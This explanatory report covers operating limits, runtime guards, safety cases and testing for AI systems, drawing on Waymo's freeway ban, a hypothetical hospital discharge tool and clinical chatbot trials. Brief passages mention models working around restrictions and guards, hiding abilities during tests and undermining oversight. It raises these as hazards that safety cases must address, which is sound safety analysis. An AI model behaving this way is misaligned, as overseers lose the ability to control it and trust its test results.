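An ODD records what designers intend a system to handle, and separate evidence is needed to show that the system can handle it. Waymo's approved domain included freeways, with no stated exception for roadworks. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt, but the DMV found that such incursions kept happening despite corrective measures, and it barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026.

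The company then stopped its freeway rides across the United States but kept serving city streets, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. To return to California's freeways, it will have to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. These conditions can arise on any road, so a domain defined by road type was probably too coarse.

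A few days later, several taxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The depth of water on a street depends on the street's slope and drains as well as on the rain, so even a strict limit on rainfall might not have kept the taxis out of flooded streets. The jams also show why stopping is not always a safe response. Stopping may protect a car's own passengers, but several stopped cars on one street could block an ambulance.

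Snow is also hard to define. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes it as a spectrum of conditions, so a limit such as "no widespread snow" needs a measurable definition before a car can detect that it has crossed it. Waymo has opened a service in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year, without saying whether its cars will drive in snow.

### Khlaaf's case for limits on general models

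Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the ODD to AI systems in general, including those built on general-purpose models. She objects that most algorithm audits examine a system's general properties and ignore where it will operate. She argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that a full assessment is intractable.

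Her lists contain 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, such as age and disability. A team that examined every characteristic in every field would have 323 combinations to study before it considered who the users were or how the system could fail. Choosing one field reduces this to 19, but a field such as "human health" is still very broad, so a useful domain has to be much narrower than a field.

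Khlaaf compares this to aviation. Authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She concludes that a company that wants to use a general model in several fields must assess the risks of each intended use.

The comparison supports her conclusion, but it is incomplete. Aviation authorities also assure components, certifying engines separately from the aircraft that carry them. An engine's certificate comes with its own operating limits, and the whole aircraft still needs to be assessed. Similarly, the intractability argument rules out a complete assessment of a general model but not narrower findings, such as that the model cannot carry out a particular attack.

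Khlaaf also distinguishes system requirements, which state what the people behind a system want it to do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause. In her example, the system requirement is that a driverless car moves into the right lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that the car does not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement but violate the safety requirement by cutting in front of a motorcyclist.

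She therefore regards "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values, as a type of system requirement that cannot replace a safety analysis. A discharge-summary tool might write exactly the short, readable summaries that a hospital ordered, and doctors might then stop reading the full record. The developers would have met their aim and still created a hazard. However, she separates aims from safety measures a little too sharply, because a developer can train a model to avoid harming bystanders, which is both.

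To help teams find hazards, she proposes five categories. The questions in the last column apply them to a discharge-summary tool.

| Category | Examples | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Health, law, finance | Does the tool only summarise, or does it also suggest treatment? |
| Users and agents | Users, people whom the data describe, data labellers, human reviewers | Who approves a draft, and who relies on it afterwards? |
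| Vector (where a hazard enters) | Sensors, training data, input data, the model, the interface | Which documents can't the tool read? |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race | Whose records are most often incomplete? |
| Assets | Data, computing power, staff, money | Could a draft expose another patient's record? |

Khlaaf asks assessors to consider every category for each hazard, even categories that seem irrelevant. One of her sample entries concerns a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples of them. Another concerns workers distressed by labelling hateful text. This harm occurs before deployment, so her framework covers more than the deployment.

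Her categories make a good checklist, but not all of them are operating limits like those of a driverless car. For example, a hospital can switch a tool off on certain wards, but it would not switch it off for patients of a certain race. It should instead check whether the tool works less well for them. A team therefore needs a list of operating limits as well as her checklist.

### A discharge-summary tool with stated limits

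Suppose a hospital designs such a tool for itself. The hospital and all its figures are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Limit | How the software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wards | General medicine and general surgery | The "draft" button appears only for patients on these wards |
| Language | Notes in English | The tool stops if it detects a note in another language |
| Document types | Typed notes, test results, and the lists of medicines and allergies | The tool cannot open scanned letters |
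| Users | Doctors who are treating the patient | Hospital login |
| Review | A doctor reads and approves every draft | The system sends nothing without approval |

The limit on review is the hardest to enforce, because the software can record that a doctor clicked "approve" but not that the doctor read the draft. Khlaaf lists nine roles that a "human in the loop" may have, including correcting errors, taking responsibility and being a "warm body". The hospital has to decide which of these roles it wants the doctor to have. A doctor with ten minutes and the record open can correct errors, but one who has thirty drafts to approve before going home will mostly just sign them.

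Now consider one hazard, "allergy omitted". A summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and the next doctor, who relies on the summary, may prescribe penicillin. Suppose the tool omits an allergy in 1 of every 500 summaries, and the hospital produces 20,000 summaries a year. That makes 40 omissions. An automatic check compares each draft with the allergy list in the record and catches 95% of them, which leaves 2. The doctors' review catches half of those, which leaves 1:

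20,000 × 1/500 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1

The calculation assumes that the check and the review fail independently, meaning that doctors are as likely to notice an omission that the check missed as any other. But the check might miss two allergies because somebody recorded them under unusual names that the doctors do not recognise either. Both omissions would then get through despite the review.

The result is much worse if the tool, the check and the doctors all rely on the same incomplete information. Suppose 10 of the 40 omitted allergies appear only in scanned letters from other hospitals. The tool cannot open these letters, and the allergy list also lacks those 10, so the check misses all of them. The check catches 95% of the other 30, leaving 1.5 on average, and the doctors catch half of those. If the doctors also rely on the list, they might catch only one of the 10 in the letters.

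| Assumption | Omissions left after the check | Omissions left after the review |
|---|---|---|
| The check and the review fail independently | 2 | 1 |
| Doctors miss the same two cases as the check | 2 | 2 |
| Ten allergies appear only in scanned letters | 11.5 | 9.75 |

In the last case, almost ten omissions a year reach the next doctor instead of one. The check may still have caught 95% of omissions when the hospital tested it, if the test included only allergies from the list. The limit on document types is part of the reason more omissions get through, although it looked like a precaution.

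Khlaaf's account of software failure gives a reason to expect such patterns. Hardware parts often fail at random, so engineers can measure their failure rate and use it in calculations. Software failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and recur under the same conditions. A rate of 1 in 500 may therefore be an average over many records in which the tool hardly ever omits an allergy and a few in which it nearly always does.

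Rates this low are also hard to measure. A study that checked 292 summaries, as the Groningen study did, would have about a 56% chance of finding no omissions. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the probability of failures in AI systems is an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Her risk index, which combines severity with frequency, is too coarse to replace the counts. An omitted allergy can kill, so it belongs in the most severe class. If it happens in 1 in 500 summaries, its frequency is "occasional", which in one of her examples means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Rates of 1 in 20,000 and 10 in 20,000 both fall below that range, although the hospital would surely care about the difference.

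The totals also don't show which patients are at risk. If most of the scanned letters belong to patients who recently arrived from abroad, those patients bear nearly all of the remaining risk. The hospital might never notice this without asking the question about protected characteristics.

### Layers of protection and runtime guards

AI developers often call measures like the automatic check "guardrails". McDermid and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, treat guardrails as layers of protection within a hierarchy of controls. Chemical plants have long used such layers. If an alarm doesn't prevent an explosion, an automatic shutdown or a relief valve still may. The hierarchy puts removing a hazard first, engineered safeguards next, and warnings and procedures last, because they depend on people following them.

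By this ranking, a better design for the hospital is to have ordinary software copy the allergy list from the record into the summary, so that the model never writes that part. This removes the hazard for the 30 allergies on the list, and the hospital no longer needs a check that catches 95% of them.

The ten allergies in scanned letters need a different layer. The tool could wait to draft a summary until somebody has read the letters and updated the list. A nurse could also ask each patient about allergies before they leave. Patients sometimes forget, but their answers do not come from the hospital's record, so asking them can reveal a gap that every other layer shares.

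In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend a similar architecture. They think engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Since nobody knows exactly how a learned component works, engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and add guards that check it while the system runs. A guard can be conventional software, which engineers understand, or an AI system that differs enough from the main one. No single failure should be able to cause an accident. They add that a specific purpose makes this much easier, because engineers can identify the hazards and work out how dependable the system has to be.

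A guard on the discharge tool could block any draft that contains a dose that isn't in the record, but no simple program can tell whether a summary emphasizes the right things. For some problems of this kind, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running several copies of the model on slightly different inputs. For example, the hospital could change only the patient's sex in a test record, from male to female, and see whether the summary then describes the chest pain as anxiety.

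Engineers can also simplify what a guard must check by dividing a domain into smaller ones, or "micro ODDs", an approach that Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) mention in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. The hospital might treat short surgical stays and long medical stays as separate domains, each with its own tests and guards, and have the system produce no draft for a patient who fits neither. This creates more boundaries, and a patient can cross one partway through a stay, for example by developing pneumonia after coming in for a hip operation.

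The preference for external guards is convincing wherever a good guard exists. Bloomfield and Rushby even call the alignment of opaque AI systems an intractable problem. That claim is harder to accept, because Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise showed that a model's tendencies can differ considerably between versions. Those tendencies also affect how well a guard works, since a model that tends to work around restrictions may try to work around the guard.

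### When the boundary runs through a conversation

A driverless car can check whether it is inside its domain by measuring its speed and position, but a language product often has to infer this from a user's words. Suppose the hospital adds a chat box where doctors can ask about a patient's record. "What was her potassium on Tuesday?" is inside the domain. "Should she restart her blood thinner?" is outside, because it calls for a treatment decision. "Is there anything in the record against restarting it?" is a request for facts, but a doctor may well treat a "no" as advice.

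If two experienced doctors sort 100 such questions and disagree about 12 of them, no detector can agree with both, so the hospital first has to write a clearer rule. One such rule would let the tool only display passages from the record. Software can enforce that exactly, but it would make the chat box little more than a search function.

Users can also leave the domain gradually. A doctor might ask about the potassium result, then what usually causes a low result, and then which of the patient's medicines to stop. Each question follows from the one before, so the doctor may not notice that the conversation has moved from the record to treatment. Some other uses happen outside the software, which cannot detect them. If a doctor copies an approved summary into a letter to an insurer, every condition in the hospital's table still holds, although nobody assessed the tool for that purpose.

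The designers also need a response for cases outside the domain, like the car's safe stop. The discharge tool can give the doctor an empty form, which is a fairly good response as long as doctors still have the time and practice to write summaries themselves. A public chat assistant has no response that is safe in every case. If its domain excludes medicine and a user describes chest pain, a refusal alone could be dangerous. The designers would have to plan for the assistant to show the emergency number, which means analysing some hazards from outside the domain.

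Bloomfield and Rushby write that correctness is difficult to specify and check for products that consist of a general language model with some instructions and perhaps the ability to operate a computer. Their remedy is therefore hardest to apply to the products that need it most. A company can still limit who uses such a product, which documents it reads and which tools it can operate. It can enforce those limits even though nobody can define which sentences are acceptable. The easiest way for the hospital to deal with questions about blood thinners is to leave out the chat box.

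### Limits derived from data

The hospital's table sets no limit on the length of stay. A two-day stay is presumably easier to summarise than a three-month one, but the hospital does not know at what length of stay the summaries start to get worse. Christensen and colleagues propose a way to derive an ODD from data. Experts usually write the ODD early in a project, and they struggle most with conditions that depend on each other. For example, an aircraft's safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility, so separate ranges for speed and weather cannot express it.

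The method describes every operating condition by numbers, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. Each recorded condition that belongs to the domain gives the conditions around it a score between 0 and 1. With a single number x, a recorded condition xᵢ and a width w, the version of the formula that the researchers use becomes:

aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2w²))

The score is 1 at the recorded condition and falls with distance, more slowly if w is large. The method then combines the scores from all the recorded conditions:

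a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × …

A new condition is inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. Suppose the hospital has recorded stays of three and five days as acceptable, with a width of one day and a threshold of 0.5. A four-day stay scores 0.85 and is inside, while a seven-day stay scores 0.14 and is outside. Christensen and colleagues choose the threshold from records they set aside, after deciding what share of acceptable conditions they can tolerate excluding by mistake. If a condition they know is outside scores too high, the program shrinks the widths around nearby records until its score is low enough.

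The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on a real case from aviation. The hospital could use it for quantities such as length of stay, number of medicines and number of pages in the record. Suppose the hospital tested the tool on long stays with few medicines and on short stays with many. Separate ranges for length of stay and number of medicines would also admit long stays with many medicines, which nobody has tested. The method would probably exclude them, and the software could then warn the doctor or refuse to write a draft.

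The method would help much less with language. Somebody has to mark the recorded conditions as inside or outside the domain, and the hospital might do this according to whether the draft contained a serious error. But the system can write a good draft for one patient and a dangerous one for another with the same length of stay and number of medicines. The method requires people to resolve such conflicts beforehand, but the recorded conditions may not include whatever made the drafts differ.

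A team could use a neural network to turn each record into numbers that reflect its meaning, but the boundary would then depend on another learned system that can fail in its own ways. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for a similar reason, since a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

### Who sets the limits

Khlaaf describes risk assessments as the work of teams with backgrounds in fields such as policy, safety, security, engineering and law. Her categories include the people whom a system's data and decisions concern, but she treats them as people to consider and gives them no part in setting the limits. In California, Waymo describes the operating domain and state agencies approve it. Bloomfield and Rushby address policymakers, engineers and "risk owners".

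The people affected often know about hazards that such teams miss. Road workers could have told a taxi company how closures vary from night to night. A family doctor who receives the hospital's summaries knows which omission causes the most trouble, and a patient from Lisbon may know that her allergy is recorded only in a letter in Portuguese. Asking them before the hospital sets its operating limits would be much easier than discovering the gap afterwards.

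Consultation also has limits. Patients cannot judge whether a check catches 95% of omissions, and a panel of five volunteers may not include anyone with a scanned letter. The hospital remains responsible for the tool whatever the panel recommends.

But some of the decisions are not technical. Engineers can estimate that ten omissions a year will get through and compare this with the number doctors make when they write summaries themselves. If doctors omit 60 allergies a year, the tool is a large improvement for patients in general, though perhaps not for those with scanned letters. The hospital could exclude these patients, but they would then wait until a doctor had time to write their summaries. Some would accept the wait to have a doctor read their letter, while others would prefer to go home sooner.

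## Assurance: what evidence supports a claim about a deployment

A hospital that has set operating limits for its discharge-summary tool still needs reasons to believe the tool is safe within those limits. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power present such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

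### Claim, context, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as material that establishes facts, such as test results, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that also requires a context. The argument must cover "a specific application in a specific operating environment".

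One example is a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires and reports their location to the ground. Its designers identified two hazards: emergency services may miss a fire or send crews to a fire that does not exist. They wrote four safety requirements. The service must locate a fire within 200 metres of its true position, report it within three hours of its start, and detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest. Its false alarms must not exceed those of an existing alert service, which averages 52 a month.

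The context belongs in the claim because the same evidence can be good enough for one region and useless for another. If the network finds 97% of the fires in test images from southern Europe, that result supports a claim about southern Europe. It doesn't support the same claim if Finland buys the system, because the forests and the summer light are different there. Even in southern Europe, the result doesn't show whether the service meets the three-hour deadline. If the satellite passes over only every twelve hours, the service will miss the deadline for about three quarters of fires, however accurate its network is.

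The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and, most recently, the Grenfell Tower fire. Regulators set goals and left companies to show how they would meet them, because detailed rules tend to fall behind the technology.

A safety case can also become a paper exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan highlighted. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence that safety cases work is lacking, and that industries adopt them because the approach seems sensible. The most obvious benefit, a modest one, is that a critic can see which step is missing from a written argument.

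### The BIG argument

"BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues at the University of York designed the argument, which has four modules, to connect work that ethicists, safety engineers and AI developers usually do separately.

| Module | What it has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | No group bears only the risks of a system |
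| System safety | The system stays safe enough both inside and outside its operating context | A monitor blocks abrupt commands to a drone's propellers |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements that the system analysis gave it | A treatment model avoids sudden changes of dose |
| General-purpose model | The model's abilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Tests show whether it can help with a biological attack |

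Work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how the levels connect. Researchers had a model learn to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses in 35% of cases. Clinicians had made such a change in only 3% of the same cases. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

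penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for small changes and grows with the size of larger ones, and λ sets its weight. The researchers also gave the model information about the relative change in dose. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8% of cases. A reviewer can trace the reasoning from the danger to the patient, through the limit of 0.75, to the new result. The 8% rate is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a full safety case would have to explain why it is acceptable.

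The system argument also has to describe how people really work. In intensive care, the official procedure may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug, then write the prescription once the patient has been treated. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but delay urgent treatment.

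For each worrying ability of a general-purpose model, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through it or that controls reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, but they concede that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining oversight, is a concern in every context. Although they would not label a model that behaves this way unsafe, they want developers to show with high confidence that their model does not, and engineers to assess the safety risk as soon as they know the deployment.

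This division of work is sensible, but it gives a product team little help with ordinary mistakes. Habli and colleagues suggest justifying retrieval, for example, in the purpose-specific module, so whoever adapts the model has to supply much of the evidence about ordinary mistakes.

### Closed models inside critical systems

The people who adapt a model often cannot inspect its internals. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, extend the BIG argument to engineers who build closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems, such as clinical chat assistants and software that explains a driverless car's decisions in real time. They warn that the process of developing these models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which were designed for specific contexts.

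The sepsis researchers could change the training objective because they controlled the model. A company that rents access to a closed model cannot add a penalty to that objective or inspect the training data. It can change the instructions, restrict inputs and outputs, add guards and run tests. Its safety case therefore needs either evidence from the provider or a design that stays safe when the model is wrong.

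The driverless car is a good candidate for the second approach. If the explanations have no effect on the steering, the company can argue that a false one cannot cause a crash, which is much easier than arguing that every explanation is true. But the argument fails if a safety driver uses the explanations to decide whether to take over, so the company would have to find out what its drivers do with them.

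### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers have also begun to write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that these safety cases use the name of an established method but leave out much of its substance.

Their main complaint is that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. A traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas most frontier safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests such as firing birds at them are only one part of the argument for their safety. A case that rests on tests of the finished model leaves out earlier decisions, such as whether to train it on material about biological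 weapons.

They also find gaps in the reasoning. One template for cyberattack abilities offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. If a model fails all 50 hacking exercises in a test, for example, a developer who concludes that it poses no risk must also argue that real attacks are at least as hard as the exercises, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that attackers will not have better tools. Any of these could be false even if the test results are correct.

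Another objection is that an influential framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only at that scale. In a hospital, a badly specified goal that could cause even one death is a hazard.

Researchers working on frontier safety cases had already answered some of this. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment, and noted that others could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Later papers by Marie Buhl, Benjamin Hilton and their colleagues discuss earlier steps in development, though Feakins and colleagues find the discussion too brief.

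The evidence available for a language model differs in kind from the evidence available for an engine. Lee and colleagues explain that developers discover a model's abilities after training rather than writing them into a specification. An aircraft engineer can calculate how well a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird strike, but nobody can calculate from a list of training documents whether a model will be able to plan an attack, so developers have to test the finished model.

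This reply justifies the emphasis on testing, but an argument is still necessary and earlier decisions still matter. Removing texts about dangerous viruses from the training data may well reduce a risk, and a test can then show whether it did. Feakins and colleagues also accept a role for tests, and their example divides the controls on each danger between development, deployment and the period afterwards. However, the example's top claim, that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, is hardly more specific than the claims they criticise.

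### Assuring a part before its use is known

Other industries have long had to assure parts whose final use is uncertain. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

Carmakers have a more flexible arrangement. Under the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about what the car will require of the part and how the rest of the car will behave, and designs the part to fit them. The carmaker, as the integrator, must check these assumptions against the actual car. If one is false, someone has to change the part or the car, or redo the analysis.

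The flat electric motor that McDermid and colleagues discuss shows why those assumptions can matter. If one motor drives both rear wheels and loses power, the car slows down but stays roughly on course. If each wheel has its own motor and one fails while the others keep driving, the car pulls to one side. The supplier might therefore assume that the car will cut power to the opposite motor within 50 milliseconds (an invented figure). This assumption is irrelevant to a carmaker that uses a single motor, but one that uses four and needs 200 milliseconds to cut power cannot rely on the supplier's analysis.

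Bloomfield and Rushby think companies that build applications on a general-purpose model must describe the environment, analyse the hazards and set the safety requirements themselves. They suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most valuable to those companies. A contract modelled on the automotive one might look like this, with invented figures.

| The provider states | The customer must ensure |
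|---|---|
| The model omits at most 0.5% of items when it copies a list from a typed English document of up to 20 pages | The documents fit this description |
| It refuses 99% of a named set of harmful requests, without further training or retrieved documents | Someone repeats the test after adding either |
| It shares much of its training data with certain other models | None of those models serves as an independent check on it |
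| It sometimes works around restrictions when it cannot finish a task | It has no access that the task does not require |
| This version will stay unchanged for two years | The product uses this version, and a replacement is ready in time |

A customer could check most of its own obligations. The weak point is the 0.5% omission rate, the figure a product team would most like to have. A motor's maximum torque follows from its physical design, but the omission rate is an average over the documents the provider happened to test. The model might, for example, often skip items when a list continues over a page break. A customer whose lists all do this would meet every stated condition and still get far more omissions, because neither side knew page breaks mattered.

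Even so, a customer would learn much more from such a contract than from a model card that lists "commercial and research use". The contract would also show which party had failed if something went wrong. For example, if the customer fed the model handwritten notes, the provider's figure never applied.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Figures like these come from testing, and passing every test only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. By the 3/n rule that applied to Pieces Technologies' advertised error rate, 3,000 independent tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The rule works because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests, which is about 5% for p = 0.1% and n = 3,000.

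The result holds only for the mix of cases they tested. If a tenth of real cases are of a kind that nobody tested, the tests are compatible with the system failing in all of them:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10%

The upper limit is now a hundred times higher. Few people would expect the system to fail every time, but they would need reasons other than the 3,000 tests. Performance on familiar cases can be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. Habli and colleagues report that which image classifier performed best depended on how much haze researchers had added to the pictures.

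Other facts about the tests also change the limit.

| Situation, with no failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 independent tests with the same mix as real use | 0.1% |
| The same, but a tenth of real cases are of an untested kind | 10% |
| The same, after 300 further tests of that kind | 0.2% |
| 3,000 tests that reword 30 questions, where all versions of a question pass or fail together | 10% |
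| 3,000 independent tests, but reviewers notice only half of the failures | 0.2% |

The 300 further tests add a lot for little effort, but somebody first has to realise that the untested kind of case exists. Combining two separate limits also lowers the confidence to about 90%. Drawing the test cases at random from real ones avoids the need to identify every kind in advance, because unfamiliar kinds then appear in roughly the right proportion. This works only while future cases resemble the ones sampled, and a company with a new product may have no real cases to draw from.

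Testing alone cannot show that a failure is very rare. To show that a machine has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers would have to run it continuously for about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without one. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing is not enough and that engineers must also know how a system works and how it fails.

Tests can also check software against the wrong requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute software-related crashes of modern aircraft to faulty requirements, and say that none happened because engineers failed to verify the software against its requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The software could have passed thousands more tests against the same requirements without exposing that danger.

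### Chatbots with and without their users

A test of a model alone leaves out the people who will use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised University of Oxford study with 1,298 British adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek medical care. For each, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers gave each participant one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the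 models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both during the conversations and in participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left things out. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information. Many participants then failed to include the right suggestion in their final answer. The models had suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people without medical training had to choose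 between them. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

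The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The percentages therefore don't show how today's assistants perform. But a gap of 60 percentage points between a model and its users is large enough that a company claiming its new assistant helps the public should test it with members of the public.

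*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. Many safety tests examine the model, or each component separately, and pay less attention to how the components reinforce or counteract each other. A filter and a model that both pass their own tests may still work badly together.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses GPT-4o in a way that requires much less of the user. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, as a safety net that runs in the background at key points such as diagnosis and treatment. It reads the officer's notes and raises an alert if something looks wrong, so the officer doesn't have to think of a question or decide which symptoms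 to type into a chat.

OpenAI and Penda published the first large study in July 2025. It covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. These are relative reductions, so if 100 of every 1,000 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, 84 would have one with it. Both organisations had an interest in a good result. Many errors do no lasting harm, so reducing them may not improve patients' health.

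A later trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from an alert could apply it to later patients treated without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

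Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers found no sign that the tool had caused harm and concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

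The tool looks slightly worse in the raw figures and better after adjustment. This may be because the two groups of officers saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, accounted for 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 9% of those seen without it. If treatment failed more often at such clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is.

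Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in the other 232. Testing the alerts alone would not have revealed how often officers followed the advice. Because the review covered only alerts, it could not measure how often the tool failed to raise an alert when it should have.

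The tool clearly improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, an announcement from one of the institutions that ran the trial, presents this as better decision-making. The officers may have made better decisions, but the reviewers judged written notes, and an officer who knows that software is reading the notes may write more carefully.

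Individual patients may still have benefited. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The adjusted results correspond to about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, or 23 fewer in the group with the tool. A trial of this size could easily fail to distinguish such an effect from chance. The tool might still be worth using, since it costs four US cents per patient.

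A safety case for AI Consult could therefore include the claim that officers used it at these clinics without any sign of harm, but not yet the claim that it prevents treatment failures. These results also could not support a version for patients at home, where nobody with a diploma in medicine would write the notes or judge the alerts.

### Monitoring and model updates

The trial ended in July 2025 and the results came out about a year later, by which time OpenAI had released several newer models. If Penda switches to one of them, the trial's findings about how officers respond to alerts may largely still apply, provided the new model does not raise many more alerts. Penda would need to check separately whether the new model's alerts are correct, and experts could do much of this by rating another 1,000 alerts.

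Penda would know that it had switched, but a company that uses a model over the internet may not know when the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that the provider can update the model without the company having any control over it, so the company cannot freeze the system it tested. The model may keep the same name while its parameters change. Three thousand tests passed by the old version are then evidence about the new one only if someone can argue that the two behave alike on the cases that matter.

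Live monitoring can be slow to reveal the change. Suppose a product handles 1,000 cases a day, and an update raises its rate of serious errors from 0.1% to 0.5%. If staff check 100 random cases a week, they have a 61% chance of finding no serious errors in the first week. They need about six weeks to have a 95% chance of finding even one, and one error in 600 cases would not be surprising at the old rate. By then the product will have made about 210 serious errors, compared with about 42 over the same period at the old rate.

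Saved test cases work much faster. If the company reruns 3,000 of them on the day of the update, it should find about 15 serious errors instead of three. But it has to know about the update, and if the new version has trouble with a kind of case missing from the set, only the live checks will find it. Companies therefore need both, along with a contract that requires notice of updates. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed until the provider retires them. That gives a company time to run the old and new versions side by side on real cases, while only the old version's output reaches anyone.

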